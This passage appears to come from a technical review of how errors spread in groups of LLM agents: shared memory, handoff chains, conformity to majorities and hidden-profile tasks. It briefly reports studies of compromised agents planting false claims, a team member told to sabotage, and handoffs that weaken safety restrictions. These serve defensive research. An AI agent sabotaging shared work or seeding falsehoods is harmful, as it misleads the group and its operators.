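A test that cuts contact between agents should change nothing else. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a clean way to do this. Agents had a store for notes that was either shared or private, and it looked the same to them either way. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote to the store in all 50 trials of each condition. They completed the joint task in 49 trials with the shared store and in none with private ones. Contact helped here, but the same design can also measure harm from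 contact.

That experiment also shows how such a comparison can fail. Claude Sonnet 5 agents had access to the shared store too, but almost never saw their partner's notes because they checked it once at the start, when it was empty, and seldom looked again. Removing the store would have changed little. Before drawing conclusions from a group that did no worse than separate agents, the operator should check the logs to see whether its members read each other's work.

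Contact with other agents also lengthens each agent's context, which may worsen its performance whatever the text is about. To control for this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each message from another agent with one of the same length about a different question. The agents worked on puzzles in which the shared evidence favoured the wrong candidate and each agent held some private evidence for the right one. When an agent and its four partners had all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4% of the time after reading their real messages and 63% of the time after reading the irrelevant ones. The content of the real messages evidently kept agents on the wrong answer. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was small and solved few of these puzzles under either condition.

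### The group with its shared record wiped

If the connected group declines faster than the separate agents, the cause could be live exchanges within a round or material that builds up from one round to the next. Wiping the shared record after every round removes the build-up in that record but leaves the live exchanges. If the extra decline then disappears, as it nearly does in the invented clinic figures, the shared record was causing it. If it continues, the operator should check the live messages and whatever the agents still hold in their own contexts.

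A shared record can spread a mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents write to a common memory for six rounds. Another agent then answered questions from that memory alone. If the memory held a false claim and nothing contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97–99% of the time, whichever of four models it used. Agents that can check the facts against other sources should do better. In another version of the experiment, agents could write to the common memory but not read it. Blocking reads is gentler than wiping the memory because it leaves the record intact for the operator to inspect.

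Wiping also removes useful information. In the scheduling tasks of *MASBench* (2026), groups that kept their negotiation history from round to round scored higher in all 12 comparisons. In *RevengeBench* (2026), single agents also did worse when they lost their conversation history each round. A wiped group will therefore often start with lower scores than an intact one, so only the change over the week is informative. A complete wipe isn't possible for the clinic group, because the agents can't extend a program that disappears every night.

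Correcting the record is a better test when it is practical. Sinha and colleagues did this with single agents by filling the history with correct answers while keeping its length and format the same. The clinic's operator could have a programmer repair the faulty time-zone function each evening and change nothing else. If the group then stops declining, the errors caused the decline, not the amount of text.

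*Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (Son, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily comparisons of this kind go wrong. The agents seemed to benefit from a long-term memory until the team discovered that nothing had ever read it. In other tests, the agents were finding their own answers from previous runs of the same questions. One apparent gain of 37 points arose because the team had repaired the program that extracted the answers in only one of the two versions, and it shrank to one point when both had the repair. Repeated runs of a single configuration also varied by 9 or 10 points, more than most of the effects the team had planned to report. With these problems fixed, memory improved accuracy by 1.5 points, which the team could not distinguish from zero.

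Their questions were unrelated, so a memory could carry little useful information from one to the next. A test of the shared record needs tasks that depend on earlier ones, as the clinic's do.

### The group with a fresh copy

In the remaining run, a new instance of the same model replaces one agent, with the same instructions but an empty context. By Sunday, problems may have built up in the agents' contexts or in the files and posts they read. If the new instance does clearly better than the other agents on the same tasks and files, the problem is in their old contexts, and restarting them should help. If it does no better, as in the clinic table, the problem is in the files and posts. The operator should also test the new instance on Monday's files to confirm that it does well on them.

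Replacing one agent provides little data, so the operator can save the group's state, start many copies of the group from it, and replace a different agent in each. A fresh agent running the same model can't test for a common cause, because it will repeat the model's mistakes. A fresh agent running a different model could, but any difference in ability would complicate the result.

The closest published experiment is one by Vallinder and Hughes, which *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes. Twelve agents played a game of giving, and after each game the higher-scoring half stayed on. Newcomers replaced the rest and chose a strategy after reading the survivors' advice and scores. This shows that habits can outlast the agents that formed them. But only successful agents passed on advice, so the experiment mixes the effect of reading the record with the effect of selection. Carlini's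 compiler project gives some informal evidence. Every session began with an empty context, so degraded contexts can't explain why new features started to break old ones.

### Why a short trial can miss the influence

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how long these runs may need to be. Imagine a shared record of many items, all correct at the start. In each round, a correct item goes wrong with probability *p* = 0.02, and the agents fix a wrong one with probability *c* = 0.03. If *e* is the share of items that are wrong, the share after the next round is

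e + p(1 − e) − ce

This stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, at *e* = *p*/(*p* + *c*), or 40%.

Now suppose the agents also copy mistakes they read, so that the chance of going wrong is 0.02 + 0.05*e*. The formula then gives *e* + 0.02 − 0.05*e*², and *e* settles at about 63%, where *e*² = 0.4.

| Rounds | Wrong without copying | Wrong with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 19% |
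| 20 | 26% | 36% |
| 40 | 35% | 54% |
| In the long run | 40% | 63% |

Group decline and single-agent decline look alike early on because there are few mistakes to copy. If the operator checks 50 items from each case after 10 rounds, the standard error of the difference is about eight points, more than twice the real gap. The operator would need about 1,000 items from each for the gap to be twice its standard error. After 40 rounds, 50 items from each are enough to reach that ratio.

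If contact instead raised *p* to a steady 0.05, perhaps because messages distract the agents, the effect would show up sooner. The share of wrong items would reach 35% after 10 rounds and end up almost as high as with copying, at 62.5%. A short trial can therefore detect that agents distract one another but miss that they copy one another's mistakes.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same limit for debating agents whose chances of switching from right to wrong and back stay constant. Whether a group improves or declines therefore depends on where it starts, and a group that starts out excellent can decline even though its agents' behavior never changes. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.03, a record that starts with half its items wrong will improve until 40% are wrong, while a record that starts with no errors will get worse until it reaches the same level.

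Simple compounding, which gave the 37% for 100 steps, is different again because the error rate per step stays at 1% and no influence is involved. The chance of a flawless chain still falls towards zero as the chain grows, because nothing repairs a broken step. An operator who records only whether each long job succeeded can't tell compounding from copying, so the runs need scores for individual steps or items.

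## Errors that grow as work passes from agent to agent

The simplest arrangement in which agents can spoil each other's work is a chain. The first agent reads the original source and writes something for the second, and each later agent sees only what the one before it wrote. Psychologists have used such transmission chains since the 1930s to study how stories change as people retell them, and the children's game of telephone works the same way. Hammond and colleagues also used a chain when they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite news articles.

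Suppose the clinic's manager posts, "Patients under 16 need a guardian's consent to book, except for emergency slots. The age limit may drop to 14 in March." One agent passes this on as "Under-16s need a guardian's consent. Limit drops to 14 in March." The exception is gone, and a possible change has become a certain one. Later agents could fix a contradiction or a garbled word from the note alone, but they can't restore the exception or the uncertainty, because nothing in the note suggests that either is missing.

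A chain also compounds the effect of any habit its agents share. If every agent cuts 5% of the text it receives, only 66% of the manager's post will remain after eight agents (0.95 to the eighth power). The shared habit is a common cause of the cuts, but the losses compound because each agent works on the previous agent's output.

### Random loss and attractors

Some of the loss along a chain is random, and different runs will lose different facts. Other changes move texts towards a particular form, called an attractor, whatever their starting point. Suppose each agent moves the length of the note it receives a tenth of the way towards 300 words. A 900-word note shrinks to 840 words at the first handoff, which few reviewers would notice, and to 373 words by the twentieth. A 100-word note grows to 276 words over the same twenty handoffs. An operator can distinguish random loss from an attractor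 by running several chains from each of several sources, because random loss makes copies of one text diverge and an attractor makes different texts converge.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turned this into a measurement. They started with 20 texts by human authors and passed each one through 50 agents running the same model, repeating every chain five times. They did this with six models and three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, the team fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

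final = I + s × initial

If *s* is between 0 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings the value closer to the attractor's position, *I*/(1 − *s*). The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* = 6 and *s* = 0.4, the position is 10 and the strength is 0.6. A text with a starting value of 20 will be at 14 after one run of 50 handoffs and at 11.6 after a second.

The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to almost nothing. Attractors were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened them on the rephrasing and inspiration tasks in the one model tested. The position of the attractor depended on the model. Texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.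 Behaviour at the first handoff did not reliably predict behaviour later in the chain. On one task, Mistral 7B began with less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but nine handoffs later Llama's was much less toxic.

A straight line describes these results only roughly. With the Llama models, positivity ended up clustered around two values, which a single attractor can't represent. But other experiments have found a similar pull. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing settles into a cycle of recurring versions. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites an experiment by Hintze and colleagues in which 700 loops from text to image and back, run across seven temperature settings, ended in just 12 visual motifs.

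### What happens to the facts

Perez and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a note could keep its tone and length while every fact in it changed. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tracked facts by having models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 texts each from news, film scripts and book summaries, and used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After each round trip, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the facts against the original text. In one original story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, the text described an explosion and a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock.

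Translating the news texts through Thai made their factual scores fall about five times as steeply as translating them through French. Mixing the two models didn't help much. Through Thai, a chain that picked a model at random for each translation did slightly better than Mistral alone but clearly worse than Llama alone. Through French, it did no better than either. When each round trip went through both French and Thai, only about 6% of the facts were still right by the tenth round trip.

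Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both slowed the loss of accuracy. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped in the first two translation round trips through French and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The stricter prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. Both tests used only Llama and 30 news texts. Even when accuracy holds steady, the chain keeps repeating any mistakes from the first two trips.

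These were small models, and stronger ones can pass on a short list of facts almost perfectly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs of twelve facts through six agents that had to reissue the whole brief each time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, and all of them when the prompt asked for every fact and for exact names and numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%. Zeng also planted a wrong name in the weaker model's chains. The name was still there three handoffs later in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format, but it did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. A wrong date that other dates depend on might behave differently.

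In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) took real files from 52 professions and gave models pairs of editing jobs that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again. Each job ran in a fresh session that received the file as the previous session had left it. After 20 jobs, the file should have matched the original, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

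The average scores declined smoothly, but individual files went through long stretches of sound work broken by sudden large losses. About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while others were close to perfect. Short trials were again misleading, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two jobs (91.5% and 91.1%) but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

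### A chain in which errors fell

Errors don't always accumulate. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in chains of agents to hallucinations, the plausible but false or unsupported statements that language models produce. The team ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and produced 1,250 responses in all.

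An AI model first split each response into individual claims. The team measured how similar the text of each claim was to reference facts on the subject, and an AI judge classed the claim as correct, unsupported, invented, contradictory or inconsistent with its context. The team combined these results into a hallucination score for each response from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Text similarity is a crude test of truth, since a claim with the wrong date can closely resemble the correct one. To follow claims along the chain, the team matched each with the most similar claim in the next response.

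| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Still wrong, but less so | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Passed on unchanged | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct, then spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Turned into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Jamshidi and colleagues found that the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in two-agent chains. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the longer chains and from 0.795 to 0.790 in the shorter ones. They conclude that later agents filter out errors but lose some valid detail in the process. They also describe chains of five and seven agents but give no results for them.

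However, the model also changed with depth in these chains. Each model's average score matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA last. For example, LLaMA's responses averaged 0.272, exactly the score for the third position. If LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims than the other models, the score would have fallen even if no agent had corrected another.

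A further experiment tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model explains a good part of the fall. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, so reading two earlier answers seems to have helped it. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, which suggests that the drop in accuracy had more to do with ending on LLaMA than with the length of the chain.

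It is harder to say whether mixing models helped. The mixed chain scored 0.272, which was better than the 0.371 for one model revising its own answer. That model was probably GPT-5.3, since the single-agent baseline has the same score as GPT-5.3 working first. If so, it is fairer to compare it with the mixed chains that also ended on GPT-5.3, which scored about 0.33, and the advantage of mixing shrinks to about 0.04. A model that answered from retrieved documents had the highest factual accuracy, which the paper gives as 0.798 in one place and 0.815 in another.

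These weren't pure chains, because every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The subjects were also ones that models learn about in training. An agent that knows how photosynthesis works can correct a bad account of it from memory, which corresponds to a higher chance of repair in the toy model above. An agent couldn't correct an error about the clinic's exemption for emergency slots this way, because models don't learn about that exemption in training.

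### Groups that can reopen the source

Most working groups are not pure chains either. The clinic agents can reread the manager's post or run a test at any time, so the telephone experiments probably overstate what they would lose. How much they overstate it depends on whether agents check the source and what they do when it conflicts with a colleague's message.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that meaning drifted as a series of agents turned a product report into an advertisement, and suggested that this happened because the agents lacked access to the report. Liu (2026) tested that sort of explanation in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Agents played 56 small text games whose hidden rules could be written in 300 characters. In one version, eight agents played one game each and left a 300-character note for the next player. In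 another, a single agent played all eight games and remembered everything. The single agent did better with all six models, including GPT-6 Astra. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain played about as well as the single agent had in its fourth game.

Scores in the chain still rose from game to game, so Liu's agents were learning slowly rather than getting worse. But they rarely recovered missing facts. With the two strongest models, a fact absent from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time. Liu then let each writer consult the full record of earlier games, while the next player still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the writers to keep a ledger of confirmed and open points had almost no effect. Most of the damage came from summarising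 summaries, which an operator can avoid by having agents write each summary from the full record.

An earlier agent's error can mislead later agents even when they have sufficient evidence to answer correctly. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a wrong message from an earlier agent caused agents with sufficient evidence to get up to 32% of the answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. In 94% of the cases the study audited, they gave the specific wrong answer in the message.

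*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes a critic who spots an overbooked schedule in existing records from a specialist who looks up a provider missing from them. Most tests are like the critic in that they check only the information already available. If an agent writes the clinic's consent test from the shortened note, the test will pass even though the program turns away teenagers with emergencies. Tools in general can't replace the source. When Laban, Schnabel and Neville gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code, the files ended up about six points worse on average. The models had no original to consult, only the current version.

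Groups do catch some of these changes. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in business settings, found signs that information had drifted in 96 of 150 episodes of one scenario, and in 60 of those the group stopped the drift before it reached the customer. But when the outcome is good, a damaged message can go unnoticed. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), handoffs weakened safety restrictions even when the subject of the restriction was still visible. Authorisation checks sharply reduced forbidden actions but left the weakened text in place for the next reader.

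Going back to the source also takes time. *Handoff Debt* (2026) had coding agents take over half-finished tasks. Agents given only the repository needed substantially more steps and tokens than those also given an account of the earlier work, so groups will keep using notes. The telephone results apply most closely when agents write notes from other notes about things they can't know from training.

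### Finding it in the logs

Qualifications are often lost first. In the same scenario of *EAIR*, 137 of 146 first summaries dropped the manager's expression of doubt, although the scope of the message changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which followed texts through 100 AI-to-AI transmissions, also found that some kinds of information vanish quickly while others last. An operator should therefore look for "may" becoming "will", exceptions that disappear, and prohibitions that turn into advice. The operator can also check the logs to see what each agent opened before it wrote. An agent that read only the last handover was working in a chain, even if it could have opened more.

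Comparing each note only with the one before it will miss most of the error that builds up across handoffs. If every handoff keeps 98% of the facts, each comparison shows little loss, yet only 67% of the facts remain after 20 handoffs. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each of 50 rephrasings with its predecessor. This is a reasonable way to check whether a text has stopped changing, but a text that has stopped changing with a mistake in it would also get a perfect score.

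An operator can confirm the mechanism by comparing step *n* with the original source. Before the work starts, the operator saves the source and lists the statements that ought to survive, including the exceptions and the doubts. A reviewer then marks each statement as right, wrong or absent in every handover, as Liu did with the notes. The marks show how much the chain has lost and at which handover. If the missing statements return when an agent rewrites that handover with the source in view, the problem was the chain and not the agent's ability. Where the work is supposed to change the document, the operator can test a copy with the reversible edits of Laban, Schnabel and Neville. In the clinic, the first note already fails the comparison with the manager's post, although every later note could match the one before it word for word.

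## Wrong answers that a majority keeps in place

In a chain, each agent sees too little of what came before. Agents that can read everything the others write may instead give so much weight to the majority view that a shared mistake becomes very hard to correct.

Suppose some of the clinic's appointments appear an hour late. Seven of the eight agents know that the booking form changed on Tuesday and blame the form. The eighth has read the time-zone function and knows that it fails on the day the clocks change. By the time it posts, it has seen seven messages blaming the form, so it agrees with them, or mentions the function once and drops it. An agent that starts a new session on Thursday finds nearly every post on the board blaming the form and will probably blame it too. The later posts make the form look more likely to be the cause without adding any new evidence.

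### What agreement is worth

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, no more often than a single agent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured where debating agents fall between these two cases. Three copies of a small model answered a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answered again. In a control version, each copy had as many turns but saw only its own earlier answers. The team estimated how strongly the agents' chances of being right were correlated, and from that calculated how many independent voters the group was equivalent to. The same formula gave about 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. On questions the agents initially disagreed on, three debaters were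 equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, depending on the model. The control agents were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

Three rounds of debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote on the first answers for two of the three models, and the third model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time, so unanimity after a discussion often just reflects the first vote.

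Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but had not yet written any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that went on to change their answer had already switched at that point, compared with 22% in the control. These agents therefore often decided before writing the reasoning that appeared to explain their decision. Still, the reasoning in another agent's message influenced them about twice as much as the answer alone, so they weren't merely counting votes.

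A correct agent often gives up its answer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested three copies of another small model and found that when they disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct copy in 35–40% of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy could fall over the course of a debate even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

### When a wrong majority can last

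In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) worked out when a majority can hold a group to an answer that its members don't favour. They tested groups of 50 agents, all using the same model, on pairs of opposing opinions such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose a side. It saw no arguments and had no memory of its earlier choice.

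Let *m* be the number of agents for opinion A minus the number for opinion B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A fitted one curve:

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures how much they lean towards A on their own.

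Take β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, and suppose A is the right answer. An agent facing an evenly divided group then chooses A with probability ½(1 + tanh 0.2), or 60%, so the agents lean slightly the right way. The formula gives these chances for other splits:

| Share of the group backing the wrong answer | Chance that the next agent picks it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 77% |
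| 80% | 88% |

If 55% of the group backs the wrong answer, an agent that reconsiders has a 50% chance of picking it, so support for that answer shrinks. If 70% back it, an agent that reconsiders has a 77% chance of picking it, and support grows until about 97% of the group agrees. The agents have the same slight preference for the truth in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the tipping point is close to a 60/40 split.

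A firmer lean removes the danger. A wrong majority can last only if β is above 1 and the lean is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. Agents exactly on that boundary would choose the right answer 74% of the time when the rest of the group is evenly divided. Agents with a stronger lean than that eventually return to the right answer from any starting point.

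De Marzo and colleagues fitted the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. More than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, fell in the region where a majority can last even when it goes against the model's own lean. They then started groups with 95% of the agents on the unfavoured side, and the region's boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family.

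The team also added stubborn agents that always supported one side, then removed them. When the sides were "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the side it did not favour, and the group stayed there after they left. When the sides were renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. In the worked example, the team's equations imply that 15 stubborn agents would be enough to move a group of 50 from the right answer to the wrong one, but only six with the right answer would be needed to move it back, because the other agents already lean that way. An operator who removes a misbehaving agent may therefore still have to correct the rest of the group.

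"Wrong" in these experiments means contrary to the group's own lean, and most of the questions were matters of opinion. The agents had no information except the votes, and the team turned off or minimized the models' reasoning. The theory also describes large groups, and among eight agents, a couple of random changes of vote could break up a majority that would last a long time among 50.

Operators can run the same test on their own questions by showing fresh agents made-up splits of the group's answers and recording what each agent chooses. If more than 70% of fresh agents pick a wrong answer after being told that 70% of the group backs it, a majority of that size will tend to grow.

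### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that larger groups became more one-sided instead of averaging out the quirks of single agents. They used the naming game, an established way to study how conventions form. Two random members of a group each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told that a wider group exists.

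The experiments tested GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of agents directly would have cost too much, so the team recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and ran simulations from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from direct runs with the models. The largest groups had around 10,000 agents.

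Interaction changed the agents' preferences in three ways. Some groups exaggerated a preference that single agents already had. Others developed one from nothing. GPT-4o agents had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
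| 1,000 | 100% |

Finally, some groups reversed their members' individual preferences. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so tests on one agent, or even on five, would have predicted the wrong result for larger groups. Some differences between models also appeared only in groups. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her" and groups of the other two models settled on "his".

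To explain the effect of size, Flint and colleagues described an infinitely large group by the share *x* of its agents in each state of memory:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here *Pₖ(i, j)* is the chance that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sums count those arriving. In nearly every case, the only resting points are the two in which every agent's memory contains only the same single word. Often only one of these is stable. If both are stable, the group's starting point determines which one it reaches. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead everyone to settle on the less likely word. In a large group, chance averages out and leaves only the built-in tendency, so every run takes the same path. The group size at which this averaging out happened ranged from two agents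 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

These results show that a trial with three agents may not predict what 100 will do. They aren't evidence that larger groups make more factual errors, because neither word is a mistake and the game rewards agents for agreeing. In a related result, De Marzo and colleagues found that as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the agents' own preferences tended to weaken, while the majority's influence held steady or strengthened.

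### Confident claims and central positions

Real agents exchange claims as well as votes, and some agents have a much larger audience than others. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gives the chance that one agent adopts another's claim as

σ(b₁c − b₂D + b₃S)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The claim is more likely to spread when its author is more confident (*c*) or has more influence from its position in the network (*S*), and less likely to spread when the two agents' answers differ more in meaning (*D*). The *b*s are positive constants.

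The formula doesn't account for whether a claim is true, so a false claim spreads as easily as a true one if its author is equally sure of it. A correction is also at a disadvantage when most of the group already holds the error, because *D* is large for every agent that needs to hear it. Both consequences follow from how the model is set up, so they need testing in real groups.

Jamshidi ran six agents, using three different models, on 1,317 factual questions and planted false claims among them. With the agents in a ring, where each saw only its neighbours, 9.1% of claims were false. This rose to 12.6% when every agent saw every other. It was highest, at 13.9%, when a few hubs had most of the connections, because a false claim that reached a hub spread to much of the group. Six agents are very few for comparing networks, but many working groups have a hub, such as the agent that hands out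 tasks or writes the daily summary.

The false claims multiplied only when someone had planted them. With one compromised agent, their share rose from 8.2% in the first round to 14.6% in the fifth. Without an attack, it stayed at about 0.6% throughout, although another table in the paper gives 1.8% for such runs, so the numbers are approximate. These experiments are better evidence about resistance to sabotage than about ordinary decline.

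The defence has three parts. An outside verifier checks each claim, agents with many false claims count for less in the final vote, and an agent drops out of the exchange if more than 20% of its claims are false. Together, these cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Verification alone cut it to 8.9%, more than half of the total improvement. The other two parts also depend on the verifier, since its verdicts determine which agents the group trusts. When 30% of the verdicts were wrong, 11.9% of the defended group's claims were false, no better than in a group with no defence.

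### Facts that only one agent knows

In the clinic example, one agent had the decisive fact and the group ignored it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that favour the right one are scattered among the members. Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile test for human groups in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found people spent much more of their discussions on facts they all knew than on facts only one of them had.

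Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate. They all know that one town has shelter, another has hotels with supplies, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to a hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

- the river is almost level with the bridge to the second town
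- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the first town
- a huge fire is blocking the truck

Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which still has a driveway. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, where discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still well below the 60.4% that people reached with all the facts. Among agents, accuracy fell from 51% in groups of three to 2% in groups of seven, although the tasks differed and the larger groups had more facts to pool.

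These models are now old, but Anthropic found the same weakness in newer ones in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17–36% with the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time. A majority required three of the four votes, which the better option would get 31% of the time if the agents voted at random. Groups of the other models therefore did about as well as random voting, or worse.

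Some of the informed agents in such tests never mention what they know. Others mention it but drop it once the group seems to agree. In both cases, the logs show a polite discussion that ends in consensus, so an operator who doesn't know about the missing fact has no reason to look further.

### Discussion that corrects errors

Discussion can also lead a group to the right answer. When Li and colleagues made agents disclose everything they knew in their first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. A lighter procedure didn't tell the agents that they had different information. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy rose to 80% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 73% with Gemini 2.5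 Flash.

Evidence that ordinary debate improves answers is mixed. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) contrasts the work of Du and colleagues, who found that debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning, with that of Choi and colleagues, who found no significant advantage over independent answers combined in the same way. A correct majority tends to survive discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but how often agents escaped from a wrong majority varied much more between models.

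Discussion seems most likely to correct an error when someone states the missing fact and the others can see that it settles the matter. On De Marzo and colleagues' curve, such a fact gives every agent a strong lean of its own, and a wrong majority can't last under those conditions. If the clinic's eighth agent posts a test that fails on the day the clocks change, the other seven can run it instead of having to decide whether to believe one agent or seven.

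### Why general scepticism is a poor remedy

Telling agents to be more sceptical of one another may help less than expected, and Anthropic's experiments suggest why. In a second test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

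The listener in this test needed to doubt a source, while the group in the hidden-profile test needed to believe one agent against the rest. Anthropic argues that if a single setting controls scepticism, raising it to fix gullibility makes a group more likely to dismiss the lone agent with the right information, and lowering it does the reverse.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found a similar trade-off in teams of different models that discussed questions for four rounds. On five standard benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3–41.1% below their best member in relative terms. Telling the teams which member was the expert didn't close the gap, because they tended to seek a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. The same tendency limited the harm done by a member instructed to sabotage the team's work.

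Assigning one agent to disagree has equally uneven results. When Li and colleagues did this in groups of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

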